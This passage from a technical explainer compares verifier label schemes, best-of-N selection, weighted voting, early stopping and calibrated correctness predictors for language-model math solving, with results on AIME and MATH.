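Giving every token the final label, as Cobbe and colleagues did, would make the score at each token an estimate of the chance that the finished solution is correct. With Qwen3-4B and 128 solutions per problem, weighted voting solved 81.4% of the 2024 AIME problems using these constant labels and 83.3% using the rising target. On the 2025 contest, it solved 68.5% and 69.3%. Each contest has only 30 problems, so these differences are too small to matter much. Constant labels are therefore the better choice for a developer who wants to use the partial scores as probabilities.

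Best-of-128 selection with the same verifier was right on 73.4% of the 2024 problems, compared with 75.4% for an unweighted vote. The verifier's scores were informative enough to improve a vote by eight points, but picking the solution with the highest score lost that gain.

Kim and colleagues also adapted their joint verifier for early stopping. The generator writes 64 solutions in parallel. Whenever one of them contains the word "Wait", the system prompts the generator for its current answer and scores it. It stops all 64 once any score passes a threshold. On MATH, this matched the probe's best accuracy in 199 seconds per problem, compared with the probe's 575. The verifier took about three of the 199 seconds.

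### Which one to train

If a system generates one answer per question, it needs a correctness predictor, since a verifier would have no other answers to rank it against. The predictor's training data should cover as many different questions as possible.

If a system generates many solutions and always returns one, calibration matters only for weighting the votes. Developers should start with an unweighted vote, which needs no training, and add a verifier only if it does better on held-out problems from the same generator. They can train the verifier on pairs of solutions if they plan to use best-of-N. For weighted voting or any threshold on the scores, training on individually labelled solutions is safer because the verifier also learns how hard each problem is.

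A system that chooses among many solutions and may also abstain has to compare the solutions and judge whether the chosen one is correct. One option is to choose the answer with a verifier or a vote, then pass it to a correctness predictor. The predictor should be trained and calibrated on answers selected in the same way, from the same number of solutions per problem and the same generator. Its input should also include the share of solutions that agree with the chosen answer and the other solutions' scores, because the chosen solution alone may not show that the problem was hard.

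This takes a lot of computation to set up. Collecting 700 chosen answers for post-hoc calibration with N at 64 means generating 44,800 solutions, although only the 700 chosen ones need labels. If N changes later, developers have to repeat the selection and refit the correction, but they can reuse the stored solutions for any smaller N. When this requires too much computation, conditional voting is a reasonable alternative. The predictor judges an ordinary first answer, and the system generates more solutions only if that answer looks doubtful. A threshold set on first answers doesn't measure the reliability of answers that win the later vote, so the system needs a separate check before it presents those with a probability.
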